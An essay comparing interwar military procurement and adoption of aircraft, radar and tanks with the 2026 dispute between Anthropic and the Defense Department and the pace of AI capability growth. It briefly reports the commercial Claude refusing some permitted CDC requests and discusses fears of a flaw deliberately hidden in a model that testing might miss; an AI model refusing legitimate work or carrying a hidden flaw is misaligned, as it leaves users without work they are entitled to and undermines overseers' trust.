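Interwar services bought a great deal of their technology from private companies, as today's services do with AI. Boeing, Vought and Curtiss sold the US Navy aircraft for its carriers, and Pratt & Whitney and Wright sold it engines. Metropolitan-Vickers, a maker of heavy electrical equipment, built the transmitters for Britain's chain of radar stations, and A. C. Cossor, a maker of radio sets, built the receivers. Rolls-Royce used its own money to begin work on the Merlin, the engine of Britain's two main fighters in 1940.

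The big difference from AI is the control the navy gained on delivery. Once it had accepted and paid for an aircraft, mechanics could take the machine apart or strengthen it for deck landings, and officers could send it wherever they liked. Boeing had no say in any of this. The navy still depended on manufacturers for spare parts and, later, better aircraft.

The American services sometimes treated the design as theirs too. Thomas-Morse designed the MB-3 fighter for the US Army, but in 1921 the army ordered 200 more from Boeing, which had offered a lower price. Manufacturers hated this practice because a company could develop an aircraft and then lose the production order to a competitor. The nearest equivalent today would be for the Pentagon to take the trained parameters of Anthropic's model and pay Google to develop them further. A frontier developer would be very unlikely to agree to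 that.

Military orders also steered design. The navy's Bureau of Aeronautics wanted air-cooled engines, because a radiator added weight and gave mechanics one more thing to repair at sea. Frederick Rentschler founded Pratt & Whitney Aircraft in 1925 to build such an engine, and the navy ordered 200 of his Wasp engines the following year. Boeing soon put the Wasp in a mail plane, so civilians also benefited from an engine the navy had wanted. But the services did not always lead. The British Air Ministry wrote its specifications for the Hurricane and the Spitfire around designs that Hawker and Supermarine had already put forward.

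With AI, most of the influence runs from the civilian market to the military. Companies train general models for the public and then adapt them for government users. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the company's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, ten thousand times the agreement's maximum value. A limit on two years of payments isn't directly comparable to the value of a whole company, but the gap suggests how little influence an order of this size gives the military over the next model. Grumman depended heavily on navy orders in its early years, so it had to care much more about what the navy wanted.

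### Four kinds of access

How much a military controls depends on how it gets the model. The table compares an interwar carrier aircraft with the three usual arrangements for AI.

| Power | Interwar carrier aircraft | Model used through a company's service | Model installed on a classified network | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a copy | Yes | No | Yes, directly or through a contractor | Yes |
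| Deciding its uses | Yes | Within terms that the company can enforce | Within contract terms that the company may have no technical means to enforce | Yes, within the license |
| Altering it | Yes | Instructions and tools only | Instructions and tools; retraining if the company agrees | Yes |
| Understanding how it works | Largely | Only by testing it | By testing it before use, though it remains opaque | By testing and inspecting it, though it remains opaque |
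| Directing the next version | Partly, through specifications and orders | Very little | A little, through feedback and contracts | Only for variants that the military trains itself |

When a customer uses a company's service, each request goes to computers the customer doesn't control, and the company can block uses it has ruled out, replace the model or end access. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a mild example. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. Nothing suggested bad faith, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but the agency needed the company's help to do its work.

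A model on a classified network is much closer to a delivered aircraft. Anthropic hands Claude to the department or to one of its main contractors, and after that the company cannot see what users type, change the model or shut it down. The installed model stays the same until it is replaced by a new one that Anthropic has trained and the department and its cloud providers have tested. Much of this account comes from a declaration by an Anthropic executive, but the government did not rebut it.

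Anthropic still has some influence over the installed copy. Its usage policy binds the customer by contract, though the company cannot enforce it technically. Anthropic also trains the model before handing it over, and that training affects which requests the model refuses.

An open-weight model gives a military more freedom than either arrangement, because its own engineers can retrain it and remove refusals they do not want. But neither access to the parameters nor any other form of purchase lets a military fully understand a model, since even the developers cannot fully explain why it behaves as it does. An interwar navy engineer could often calculate the load at which a wing would fail. The department's testers instead give a model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people, which shows how it behaves in the cases they thought to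 try.

### How Anthropic and the Department of Defense fell out

A 2026 dispute over Claude brought several of these powers before the courts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had supplied Claude Gov, a version for national security users, since March 2025. The department had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage policy allowed the military to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

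In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted to keep the limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

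Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, given the harm a mistake could do. The company defended the limit on surveillance because it believed AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had never anticipated, so "lawful" was too weak a test. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier if it preferred.

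The department objected to a supplier having any say over what the military may lawfully do. Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that his concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, described a meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company for an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably object to making that call during an operation.

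An executive's question to a contractor made matters worse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military software company, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department he had no objection to the use.

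The interwar comparison helps to separate Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons from its limit on surveillance. An aircraft maker might well have warned the navy that a fighter would lose its wings in too steep a dive, but the navy decided whether to dive. The weapons limit was a similar warning that Anthropic had made a condition of sale. The surveillance limit was partly a judgment about citizens' rights, which reliable technology would not have settled. A manufacturer's engineering knowledge gives it more authority on reliability than on citizens' rights, though it may refuse to sell for either reason.

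At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline of February 27 and made two threats that were hard to reconcile. If the company refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers who might compromise sensitive systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that it was essential to national security. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government later conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all business.

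Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying he thought the two sides were "very close".

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth used two laws, and the law firm Jones Walker explains that the challenges under them went to different courts. Anthropic challenged the designation under the narrower law, a 2011 statute on defense supply chains, in a federal trial court in California. The other challenge, under a 2018 procurement law that covers the whole federal government, went directly to the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. According to an early analysis in Lawfare, Claude did raise some real questions about a vendor's reliability, but Hegseth had gone further than the law allowed.

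On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The 2011 statute concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read it as covering hidden attacks, and Anthropic had insisted on its terms openly. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The government's fears were also hard to believe because it had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to defense and kept negotiating after calling the company a threat. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another vendor.

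The appeals court had already signaled a different view in April, when it declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. MeriTalk quotes its reluctance to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On September 25 the court ruled 2-1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law covers the risk that any person, whatever their motive, may manipulate a product so that it stops performing its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions. They also held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

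Judges Katsas and Rao called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and make military operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). They did not think Hegseth had to examine every use of Claude by contractors before making a clean break with Anthropic.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the statute lists "manipulate" alongside verbs such as "sabotage", she concluded that the word means deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer had made a related argument at the hearing, saying that the government could just not buy a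 model that failed to meet its needs.

The two rulings are compatible because the laws define the risk differently, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts also agreed more about the technology than their verdicts suggest. In a declaration on March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. Katsas also relied on updates, writing that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

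The government's best argument concerns the power to direct the next version. The supplier cannot interfere with a copy it has no access to, but that copy soon becomes outdated, and the supplier decides how its replacement behaves. Lin pointed out that the department tests each new model before using it, and that the government had not explained why tests would miss a problem. Testing would probably catch a model that often refused orders, but it is less likely to catch a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances, especially if someone hid it on purpose.

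But this worry applies to every supplier, since opacity is not unique to Claude, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes. The government's lawyer said at the hearing that the main issue was trust. Excluding Anthropic could therefore get the department a more agreeable supplier, but not a more transparent model. The designation may have given the department more power over how models are used, since other companies saw how much a refusal could cost them. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, far more than the department had agreed to pay for Claude.

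On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch.

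### What the government did about its dependence

The department moved to other models while the courts were deciding. Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of its classified work had moved and that he expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute. If he is right about the pace, the department replaced a deeply embedded model in about seven months, much faster than an interwar air force could have replaced its main fighter. Michael said that users of Palantir's Maven system preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, although he was not a neutral judge.

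The department had already started signing up more suppliers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. With eight suppliers, the department can more easily drop one or use competition among them to negotiate price or terms, though it still does not train the models itself.

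In June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers most of the five powers. It directs agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors and lets them adapt open-source models or develop their own where commercial products are unsuitable. They must also ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of a system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

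If Lin's account of Claude Gov is correct, the installed model already met most of the technical part of this rule, because Anthropic could not shut it off or change it. The rule matters more for models that agencies use through a company's service. A contract may forbid the company to cut off the service, but the company could still do so, and a court might not rule until the operation was over. The ban on preventing use could also cover limits like Anthropic's, but it does not let the government decide what a company trains next.

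Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, developers would voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA), the department's signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, based on their ability in cyber operations. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days, but the White House shelved it after the industry complained of overregulation.

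The order says nothing in its section on new models authorizes mandatory licensing. The government can therefore look at a model early if the company agrees, but the order does not let it demand changes. Early access should still help it understand the model and prepare defenses. A model with modest cyber skills might also fall outside the arrangement, even if it were very good at planning or weapons design.

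The companies promised the military still less in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29, four days after Anthropic lost its appeal. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) The accord does not give the department a copy of anything or a say in what the companies build. According to Basu, the one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, while Amodei called it only "a start".

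### Models that stay inside the companies

Early access would help only with models that a company is ready to share. The leading developers have stronger models than the ones they have released, so a military may not know the current state of the art, let alone have it. The memorandum describes a "capability gap" between what the public can use and what national security staff can use. A defense official may therefore be using an older or more restricted model than the public has, and the public's model is weaker than the developers' best.

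One official told Vincent that, with a paid Claude subscription at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let users build agents or connect the model to their inboxes. This is one person's informal comparison, but it shows how easily a user could mistake the limits of a government system for the limits of AI.

Anthropic's Mythos shows how the government can learn of a stronger model. Anthropic briefed senior officials before it made Mythos, which has strong cybersecurity skills, available outside the company. The early briefing was useful, but Anthropic chose when to give it. The company announced the model on April 7, only weeks after Hegseth had called Anthropic a supply chain risk. News reports in the court record indicated that the NSA had begun to deploy Mythos, even though the agency is part of Hegseth's department.

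An interwar aircraft company had less reason to hide its best work than an AI company does. It had to show the navy a prototype to make a sale, whereas an AI company can benefit from an unreleased model by using it in its own research. An AI company may also withhold a model because it thinks release would be dangerous, and a military might welcome that if release would also give a rival access.

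### Open weights, government computers and a state-run project

One reply is that a military could recover the lost powers, for example by buying broader rights in the models it already uses, such as the right to retrain its copy. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes a department that had published a coherent strategy for acquiring such rights and then used threats and punishment to pursue it against Anthropic. Companies would presumably charge a lot for those rights, because a leaked or copied model could give away most of what they have to sell.

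Open-weight models come closest to giving a military the control the navy had over the Langley. A military can keep its copy indefinitely, retrain it on secret data and run it without telling anyone. One drawback is that the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, and an American military that worries about hidden flaws in Claude would have to worry at least as much about flaws in those. It could start from a weaker American model, but either way it would need skilled engineers to retrain, test and secure the model. Opponents could also download the same model.

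How much the lag matters depends on the task. An older model is probably good enough to summarize supply reports. In cyber operations, where the opponent may have the newest commercial model, a lag of a few months could be decisive.

Trump's memorandum asks officials to plan high-security government facilities for running advanced AI systems at scale, along with a test range, if Congress provides the money. On its own machines, a military could keep a copy of a model beyond the supplier's reach and run it during a crisis without competing with civilian customers. It would have to pay for buildings, electricity and chips that go out of date quickly, and it would still depend on models built by others.

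A state-run project could in principle provide every power on the list except a full understanding of the model, which the companies also lack, but it would be extremely expensive. Basu mentions a report that OpenAI alone was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding in September 2026. The government would have to attract researchers away from companies that pay very well, and each one it hired would be a loss to civilian industry, which is the ultimate basis of military strength if Ding and Dafoe are right. The memorandum plans a far smaller commitment, a reserve of outside experts.

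In 1924 the British government set up something like a competition between state and private construction. It planned two large passenger airships, R100 to be built by a subsidiary of Vickers and R101 by the Air Ministry's own works. R100 flew to Canada and back in the summer of 1930. R101 crashed in France that October on its way to India, killing 48 people. Two airships are too few to support general conclusions about public and private engineering, and politicians had been impatient for the flight to India. But the Air Ministry was R101's builder, customer and inspector, and a secret state AI project could easily have the same weakness.

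The US Navy tried a more modest kind of state production. It had run an aircraft factory in Philadelphia since the First World War, and in 1934 Congress required it to have at least a tenth of its new aircraft and engines built in government plants. Companies built most of the rest. The factory helped the navy judge what an aircraft ought to cost, and it meant that the navy employed some engineers who had built aircraft themselves. A government laboratory that trained mid-sized models could help the department in similar ways, for a small fraction of what it would cost to match the frontier developers. Its staff would know which questions to ask a developer and which answers to doubt, but they would still need the developer's permission to examine a stronger, unreleased model.

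## How much time militaries have to learn

The US Navy had plenty of time to learn, as well as control of its equipment. The Langley entered service in 1922, and the navy first fought a carrier war nearly twenty years later. In between, it held large exercises almost every year, with many of the same ships. Its aircraft changed from fabric-covered biplanes to metal monoplanes, but the Saratoga, which entered service in 1927, could still launch the newer planes in 1941, and much of what officers learned one year remained useful the next.

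Few technologies of the period got as long a peacetime trial.

| Technology | Start | Working force or system | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American carriers | Langley enters service, 1922 | Carrier fleet at war, December 1941 | About 19 years |
| German armor | First panzer divisions, 1935 | Invasion of France, May 1940 | Under 5 years, after more than a decade of study |
| British radar | Daventry test, February 1935 | Chain of coastal stations, September 1939 | About 4.5 years |
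| US Navy radio | First opportunity, 1899 | Full integration, about 1914 | About 15 years |
| Electric power in American factories | Practical light bulb, 1879 | Large-scale use, 1920s | About 40 years |

Electricity took many decades to spread through armed forces as a whole, as Ding and Dafoe found.

Radar is the closest interwar match for the speed of AI. In February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins used a receiver in a field near the BBC's shortwave transmitter at Daventry to pick up the echo of a bomber about eight miles away. By September 1939 about twenty stations covered Britain's eastern and southern approaches. Watson-Watt saved time by settling for crude equipment. He advised giving the forces the third-best set because the second-best would come too late and the best would never come.

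Four and a half years understates how long militaries usually need, though, because Britain already had a system for reporting aircraft and directing fighters, and a government committee of scientists was looking for this kind of device. Even so, the network still made bad mistakes in 1939. Three days into the war, a false alarm sent up British fighters, radar operators took some of them for Germans, and Spitfires shot down two Hurricanes. The Royal Air Force had most of a year to fix such problems before the Battle of Britain. The coastal stations worked in much the same way throughout, so an operator who learned to read the screen in 1938 could still use that skill in 1940.

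### A tenfold change between exercises

AI models don't stay the same for that long. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, double about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

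At one doubling every 3.6 months, a military that holds one big exercise a year will see about 3.3 doublings between exercises. The Department of Defense starts preparing a budget roughly two years before it can spend the money, and about 6.7 doublings occur in that time.

$$2^{12/3.6} \approx 10 \qquad\qquad 2^{24/3.6} \approx 100$$

Planning from last year's test fails because models improve too quickly. Suppose a staff tested the best public model in November 2025 and found that it usually failed at software jobs of more than three hours. The finding would have been correct, but on this trend the three-hour limit would grow tenfold by the next exercise. A requirement that officials write around today's models could be out of date by a factor of a hundred by the time it is funded.

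This extrapolation is not a forecast. The same rate, sustained for the four and a half years that British radar took, would give 15 doublings, a factor of about 33,000, and 27 hours would become some 440 years of full-time work. Nobody has evidence that the trend will last that long, and it's hard to say what a 440-year software task would be. The rate also doesn't fit the recent past perfectly, since projecting it back from 27 hours gives about 34 minutes for March 2025, when METR's figure was about an hour.

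One weakness in the yearly factor of ten is that METR has to estimate how long a task takes humans when no human tester finished it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which keeps the yearly factor between about 8 and 13. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon might really be 12 hours or 62. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 is only a little over four months of progress, so a planner who uses a year-old test makes a bigger mistake.

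A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always reflect the same amount of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range of similar difficulty, tasks got harder fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs, so the problem affects the older part of the trend more than the recent part. There is less evidence on long tasks, however. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January also had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or longer.

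The bigger difficulty for a military is that a headquarters needs work done right more than half the time, and can rarely check that work automatically. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, using a stricter standard of 80% success. He estimated that the trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Naam derived the 26.7 hours indirectly, from an index of model capability. Critics object that the index may be a poor guide and that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Even if his ratios are ten times too high, the trend would still imply a horizon at least 13 times as long as the companies' internal figures.

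Other measurements give similar results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs the company's models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six leading models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, though newer models improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on that task within a year (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

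A military staff can't update last year's test results by multiplying them all by the same factor, because a model's skill at finding software flaws may have improved far more than its skill at judging a campaign plan. The staff would have to test both skills again to find out.

### Why adoption may stay slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and adoption, which moves only as fast as people and organizations change their habits, rules and workflows. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed about two thirds of cases in hospitals. The hospitals could discover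 this by treating patients, whereas a peacetime military gets little feedback of that kind.

Software companies are a good test of the argument because programmers adopted AI early and need few permissions to use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% once they had autonomous ones. The gains were smaller at later stages of production. MIT Sloan reports increases of 50% for projects and 30% for software releases. The researchers found somewhat more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total use.

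Their explanation is that people still do the steps between writing code and releasing it, and those steps limit the whole process. Demirer and colleagues put a number on this, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Economists have a standard formula for such cases. If AI effort $A$ and human effort $H$ carry equal weight (an assumption made here only to keep the example simple), output is

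$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the exponent of −3 follows from the 0.25. Set both kinds of effort to 1 and output is 1. Now let AI effort grow without limit while human effort stays the same. The first term vanishes, and output rises to the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. Unlimited AI would add only 26%.

A military has more of these human steps than a software company. Someone has to certify that a system is safe for a classified network, write the contract, clean up the data, train the users and change the procedures. If 180% more coding led to only 30% more releases at companies that were free to move fast, a tenfold gain on a benchmark could easily lead to a very small gain in a headquarters. But the study compares activity and output over a short period, so it can't rule out that releases will catch up later, as factory output eventually did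 after electrification.

### Whether AI could shorten the delay

The 26% ceiling applies only while people do the steps that now need them. The main argument for fast diffusion is that AI will do some of these steps, which would raise the ceiling. On this argument, AI systems would do the research that improves the next systems, as well as the paperwork, data cleaning and training that delay adoption.

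The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is fairly strong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results, and OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than its counts of code and experiments. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR, which studied Anthropic from the inside, found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speedup. Outsiders can't check much of this, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic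 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a more direct measurement from a small pilot. Researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either an older or a newer Anthropic model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The task suits AI well because speed is easy to score.

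Research may hit a bottleneck of its own, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest versions of this view, because computing power didn't hold it back. He still finds it plausible that the limit will appear later.

Apart from the pilot, all of this evidence concerns companies that build AI. Their staff own the data, write the tools and can change a procedure in an afternoon. Faster research at Anthropic gives the Pentagon better models sooner, but it doesn't train officers to use them. If research speeds up and adoption doesn't, the gap between what models can do and what a military does with them grows.

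There is some evidence, though less, that AI speeds up organizational work. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, say that AI can draft contracts in hours instead of weeks. They also describe a Pentagon program to help operations centers around the world make sense of large amounts of data. It reached a minimum working version in eighteen months and went into global use six months later. Radha Plumb used to run the office in charge of the program, so she isn't a neutral judge, and work on modernizing the centers had already been going on for several years. Still, two years would be quicker than British radar, which also built on an earlier system. Two years is also long enough for the factor of a hundred.

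The department moved faster when it replaced Claude, taking about seven months, or roughly two doublings. That job was easier because users already had software and procedures that another model could fit into. Once a headquarters has made those changes, it can take in a better model much as the Saratoga took on better aircraft. I expect the most realistic way for AI to shorten the delay is through quick upgrades after slow work on the first version of a use, for as long as the use stays the same. A use that needs new authority for commanders or a new kind of specialist would still depend on how quickly people could grant that authority or train those specialists. For example, an AI can write the syllabus for a year-long course in minutes, but the course will still take a year unless someone decides to shorten it.

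### Three clocks

The pace of change in military AI depends on at least three rates: how fast capability improves, how fast a military adopts it, and how fast a rival adopts it. Arguments based on the interwar analogy tend to combine these into one. Between the wars, the first two rates stayed fairly close because the armed forces paid for much of the development and the same people often improved a device and taught others to use it. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, keep improving their systems whether or not their military customers have caught up.

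Whether an old test result still holds depends on capability, and so does how long to rely on a restriction or a defense that assumes models can't do something. The relevant figure for both is 3.6 months, at least for software and cyber operations, so a judgment more than a few months old deserves suspicion.

The pace of adoption determines when to train people, rewrite doctrine and expect a real gain in fighting power. A person can, without contradiction, think that AI capability will keep doubling and expect little change in a particular headquarters for five years. An official who cites the doubling time as proof that a force will be transformed by next year is making the mistake that Demirer and colleagues measured in software companies.

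The danger of a delay depends on how fast the rival is moving. If the rival is just as slow, a military loses little by taking an extra year to test a system properly. Plumb and Horowitz write that Chinese adoption is accelerating, but they mostly point to subsidies, stolen intellectual property and access to American chips. These help China build or obtain AI, but they are little evidence of whether a Chinese brigade can use it.

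A military can have a technology for years before it uses it well, as Germany did with radar. German firms had working radar sets in the mid-1930s, and some German radars of 1939 were technically better than Britain's coastal stations, yet Germany took until 1943 to build a proper air defense system around them. A British planner who knew only about the equipment would have badly overestimated Germany's air defenses. Rich countries can also be slow to adopt civilian technology. Ding and Dafoe calculate that the United States' rate of computerization was nearly double Japan's from 2000 to 2005, decades after the personal computer appeared.

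Even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, a rival could keep gaining for years by making better use of existing models. The German army gained on its enemies this way in the 1930s, although its tanks were much like theirs.

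## Which organization is given the mission

Some organization has to be responsible for making better use of existing AI models. Between the wars, the clearest success went to an organization with mission ownership, meaning it had the task, the budget, the authority and the career posts for a military function. The US Navy's aviators had most of these from 1921. British naval fliers answered to two services, and American tank crews belonged to the infantry, which wanted tanks mainly to support its riflemen.

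### The Bureau of Aeronautics

Before 1921, one US Navy bureau handled airframes, another handled engines and a third handled weapons. Congress put most of this work into a single Bureau of Aeronautics with its own budget. William Moffett, its first chief, had commanded a battleship and held the Medal of Honor, so other admirals could hardly dismiss him as an outsider. In 1922 he qualified as an aviation observer, which gave him some standing as an airman and did not require him to learn to fly.

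Moffett also benefited from having an opponent in Billy Mitchell, an army air service general who was campaigning for an independent air force that would have taken the navy's aircraft. Moffett could warn his fellow admirals that they might lose aviation if they neglected it. A reorganization can't easily reproduce that pressure.

In 1926 Congress authorized 1,000 naval aircraft over five years and reserved command of carriers and naval air stations for officers qualified in aviation. Few of the navy's first fliers were senior enough to command a ship as big as the Lexington, so ambitious captains went to flight school. Ernest King earned his wings in 1927, at 48, after about five months of training, and took command of the Lexington in 1930. William Halsey earned his at 52 and took command of the Saratoga. Some of the early fliers resented these latecomers, but the navy gained senior officers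 who understood aircraft and knew the rest of the fleet.

The bureau never controlled everything to do with carriers. Other bureaus designed the ships, and fleet commanders ran the exercises. The Bureau of Navigation, which handled personnel, assigned the officers, and Moffett fought with it over aviators for years. A strong owner of a mission can also push a bad idea as hard as a good one. Moffett used his position to promote giant airships as scouts for the fleet, and he died with 72 others when one of them, the Akron, crashed off New Jersey in April 1933.

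### British fliers and American tanks

The British government merged the army's and navy's air arms into the Royal Air Force in April 1918. The navy lost about 2,500 aircraft and 55,000 people, including most of the officers who knew about flying at sea. Under a 1924 compromise, the navy supplied 70% of the pilots for its carriers, and those pilots held rank in both services. The Admiralty paid for the aircraft and the Air Ministry procured them. Flying from carriers did little for an officer's career in either service. In July 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defense, decided to return carrier aviation to the navy, which took full control in May 1939, less than four months before the war.

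Dual control explains only part of Britain's trouble with carrier aircraft. The Admiralty wanted fighters with a second seat because it thought a pilot needed a navigator to find the ship again, and the extra man made the aircraft slower. The Royal Air Force also ran air defense very well, with Hugh Dowding commanding both the fighters and the radar stations. Aircraft were central to air defense but only one part of a fleet's work, and the RAF, which owned the carrier aircraft, had other priorities.

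The United States assigned its tanks to a single branch, which held back their development. The National Defense Act of 1920 abolished the wartime Tank Corps and gave tanks to the infantry, which then had the task, the budget, the authority and the posts. From 1922, official policy was that tanks were mainly for helping riflemen advance. Dwight Eisenhower, then a young tank officer, argued in print for faster tanks used in larger numbers. He later recalled that the chief of infantry told him to keep such ideas to himself or face a court-martial. When the cavalry acquired tanks in the 1930s, it called them "combat cars" to get around the law. The War Department did not create an Armored Force until July 1940, after France fell. It set up the force as a "service test" because a new branch would have needed an act of Congress.

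Lack of money also held American tanks back, and Britain's separate tank corps shows that an organization devoted to a new technology can fail too. These cases are few and each has other explanations, but they suggest that giving an organization responsibility for a new technology helps when its success depends on that technology and its people remain part of the force that has to use it. Moffett's bureau met both conditions. The American infantry could succeed, by its own standards, without good tanks, and the British tank corps never persuaded the rest of the army to reorganize around its ideas.

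### Why promotion matters

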